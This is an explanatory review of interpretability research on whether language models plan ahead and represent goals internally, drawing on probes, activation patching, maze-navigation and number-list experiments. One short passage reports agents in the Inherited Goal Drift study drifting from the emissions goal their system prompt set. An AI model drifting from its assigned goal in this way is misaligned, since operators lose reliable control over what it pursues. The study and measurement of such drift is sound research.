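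The formula also allows the opposite result, in which a habitual plan remains more likely than the requested one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the habitual plan has a prior probability of 0.8 and the requested plan 0.2, and that the prompt fits the requested plan twice as well. The habitual plan then has a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The model's first words can shift this in either direction. If they fit the requested plan five times better than the habitual one, the requested plan rises from 33% to 71%. If they fit the habitual plan five times better, that plan rises from 67% to 91%.

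To test their account, Yan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of 60 random British adults in a row. They repeated this with 69 starting heights and used regression to predict upcoming heights from the models' activations. Across the whole list, the predictions quickly got worse for heights further ahead. But predictions of the third height ahead improved as the list grew, until they explained almost 80% of the variation in Llama's heights and nearly all of it in Qwen's.

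Better prediction may not reflect more planning. The models always wrote their most likely token, so a long list could settle into a repeating pattern. The third number ahead would then be predictable even if the model planned nothing, as in the counting example from Hanna and Ameisen. A useful control would predict each number from the earlier numbers alone.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked them to continue the list. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers moved back towards the mean. The researchers then gave Llama only the 64 numbers it had written and asked it to continue again, and its first number averaged 9.4.

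The other results are less consistent. Llama's first number changed significantly for five of the seven true means, moving closer to the mean for three and further from it for two. Qwen's first number didn't change significantly for any of them. Yan and colleagues also note that free text may behave differently from lists of numbers.

If their account is right, a measurement at the end of the prompt captures only the model's first plan. The model might start with a habitual target and replace it a few words later, or switch to a habitual target after starting with another. To find out, an experimenter would have to repeat the measurement as the model writes, and swap the text written so far while keeping the prompt the same.

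Some behavioural evidence suggests that existing text competes with the prompt. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests, the most effective hint was an answer that the researchers had inserted as the model's own earlier reply. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents whose system prompt told them to minimise emissions first and maximise profit later. Most models sometimes drifted from the goal that applied at the time. In some runs, newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had carried out the first phase. Such tests can show that a model doesn't follow a stated goal, but not which target it represents internally.

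### What would count as an assembled plan

Sion separates three claims that are easy to run together. Activations may contain information about a possible future, the model may have worked that future out, and the result may have influenced its choice. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Sion proposes four comparisons, which would look like this in a path-finding task:

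| Comparison | What the experimenter does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Changes only where a path leads, keeping the model's choice the same | The signal tracks that path |
| Resistance to reconstruction | Compares the probe with others that use only the prompt, the choice or the names of the stops | Those simpler sources don't explain the signal |
| Computation | Makes the search harder and measures how the activations change | The model builds or organises the path in a particular way |
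| Causal intervention | Alters the represented path | The path contributes to the output |

Showing that a model has assembled a plan would require evidence of the last two kinds, as well as a signal that survives the first two. The cosine example goes further than most, because the result changes with the suggestion and suppressing the features changes the number, but it involves only one intermediate step. The probes and information measures described above mainly concern what the activations contain.

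Sion's own experiments, which cover only the first two comparisons, show how easily a probe can mislead. Gemma-4-31B had to choose between two first moves on a small map. A probe for the second stop on the path the model rejected was right for both maps in only 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a simple method based on features of the text and the model's choice. Later checks showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even stops named in the prompt.

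An improved probe did much better, at 68.8%, but the task had only two possible second stops, so anyone who could identify the one on the chosen path could find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 81.8%. Sion then gave the rejected path two possible continuations and swapped which of them led to a reward. When the names of the stops gave no clue, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It could identify the first stop on the chosen path 88.6% of the time, so the near-chance result wasn't simply due to an insensitive probe. Another method might still find a representation that this one missed.

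### Moving the goal

In the closest published experiment to a goal swap, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes drawn in text, with "A" for its position and "G" for the goal. The prompt asked for the shortest route, and the model reasoned briefly in writing before giving one move at a time. Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to its accuracy, so the model doesn't simply favour certain directions.

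The researchers then made pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They copied activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the maze tokens or at the token just before the answer.

Patching at either position reveals little about a plan. Replacing the activations at every layer of the maze tokens amounts to giving the model the other maze, and replacing them at the token before the answer may only swap a finished decision. An early plan would more likely show up at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning, where patching had no effect. But the model can attend to the maze again while it reasons, so this null result doesn't rule out an early plan.

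Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's upcoming moves from its activations. Before the model reasoned, the decoder identified the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵). A stricter baseline is a decoder that detected only that the goal was down and to the right, and guessed between those two moves. It could match a given five-move route about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). After the reasoning, the decoder was more accurate on the next move (66% against 42%) but less accurate on sequences of five or more moves. The reasoning may replace a rough route with a decision about the next step.

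The model also sometimes pursued an object that did not help it reach the stated goal. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned this habit in training, since keys usually bring progress in games. But the prompt also stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door, so the instructions could have led it to the key. Removing that rule from the prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

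Other work on goals does not answer the same question. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses a block-stacking task to test whether models represent which facts about the blocks are true and which moves are valid. It does not test whether changing the requested stack changes a later move that the model already represents. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) patches and steers goals, but in a model that controls a robot.

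The clearest mechanism comes from outside language models, in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) finds that the network extends its plan forward from the box and backward from the target, and retreats when a path hits a wall. The game always sets the network's goal, so the study can't show how an instruction would affect planning.

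In a direct test, the experimenter would show a language model a map before naming the goal, with written reasoning switched off. They would pick two goals whose routes share the first stop but differ at the second, then copy the activations at the end of the prompt from the run with one goal into the run with the other. Because the first stop is the same, the copied activations couldn't change the second stop just by changing the next token. If the second stop did change, the activations might contain the new route or only the name of the new goal. Blocking the model from attending to the map once it starts writing would help distinguish these two possibilities, since a model that still wrote the right second stop would probably have worked it out in advance.
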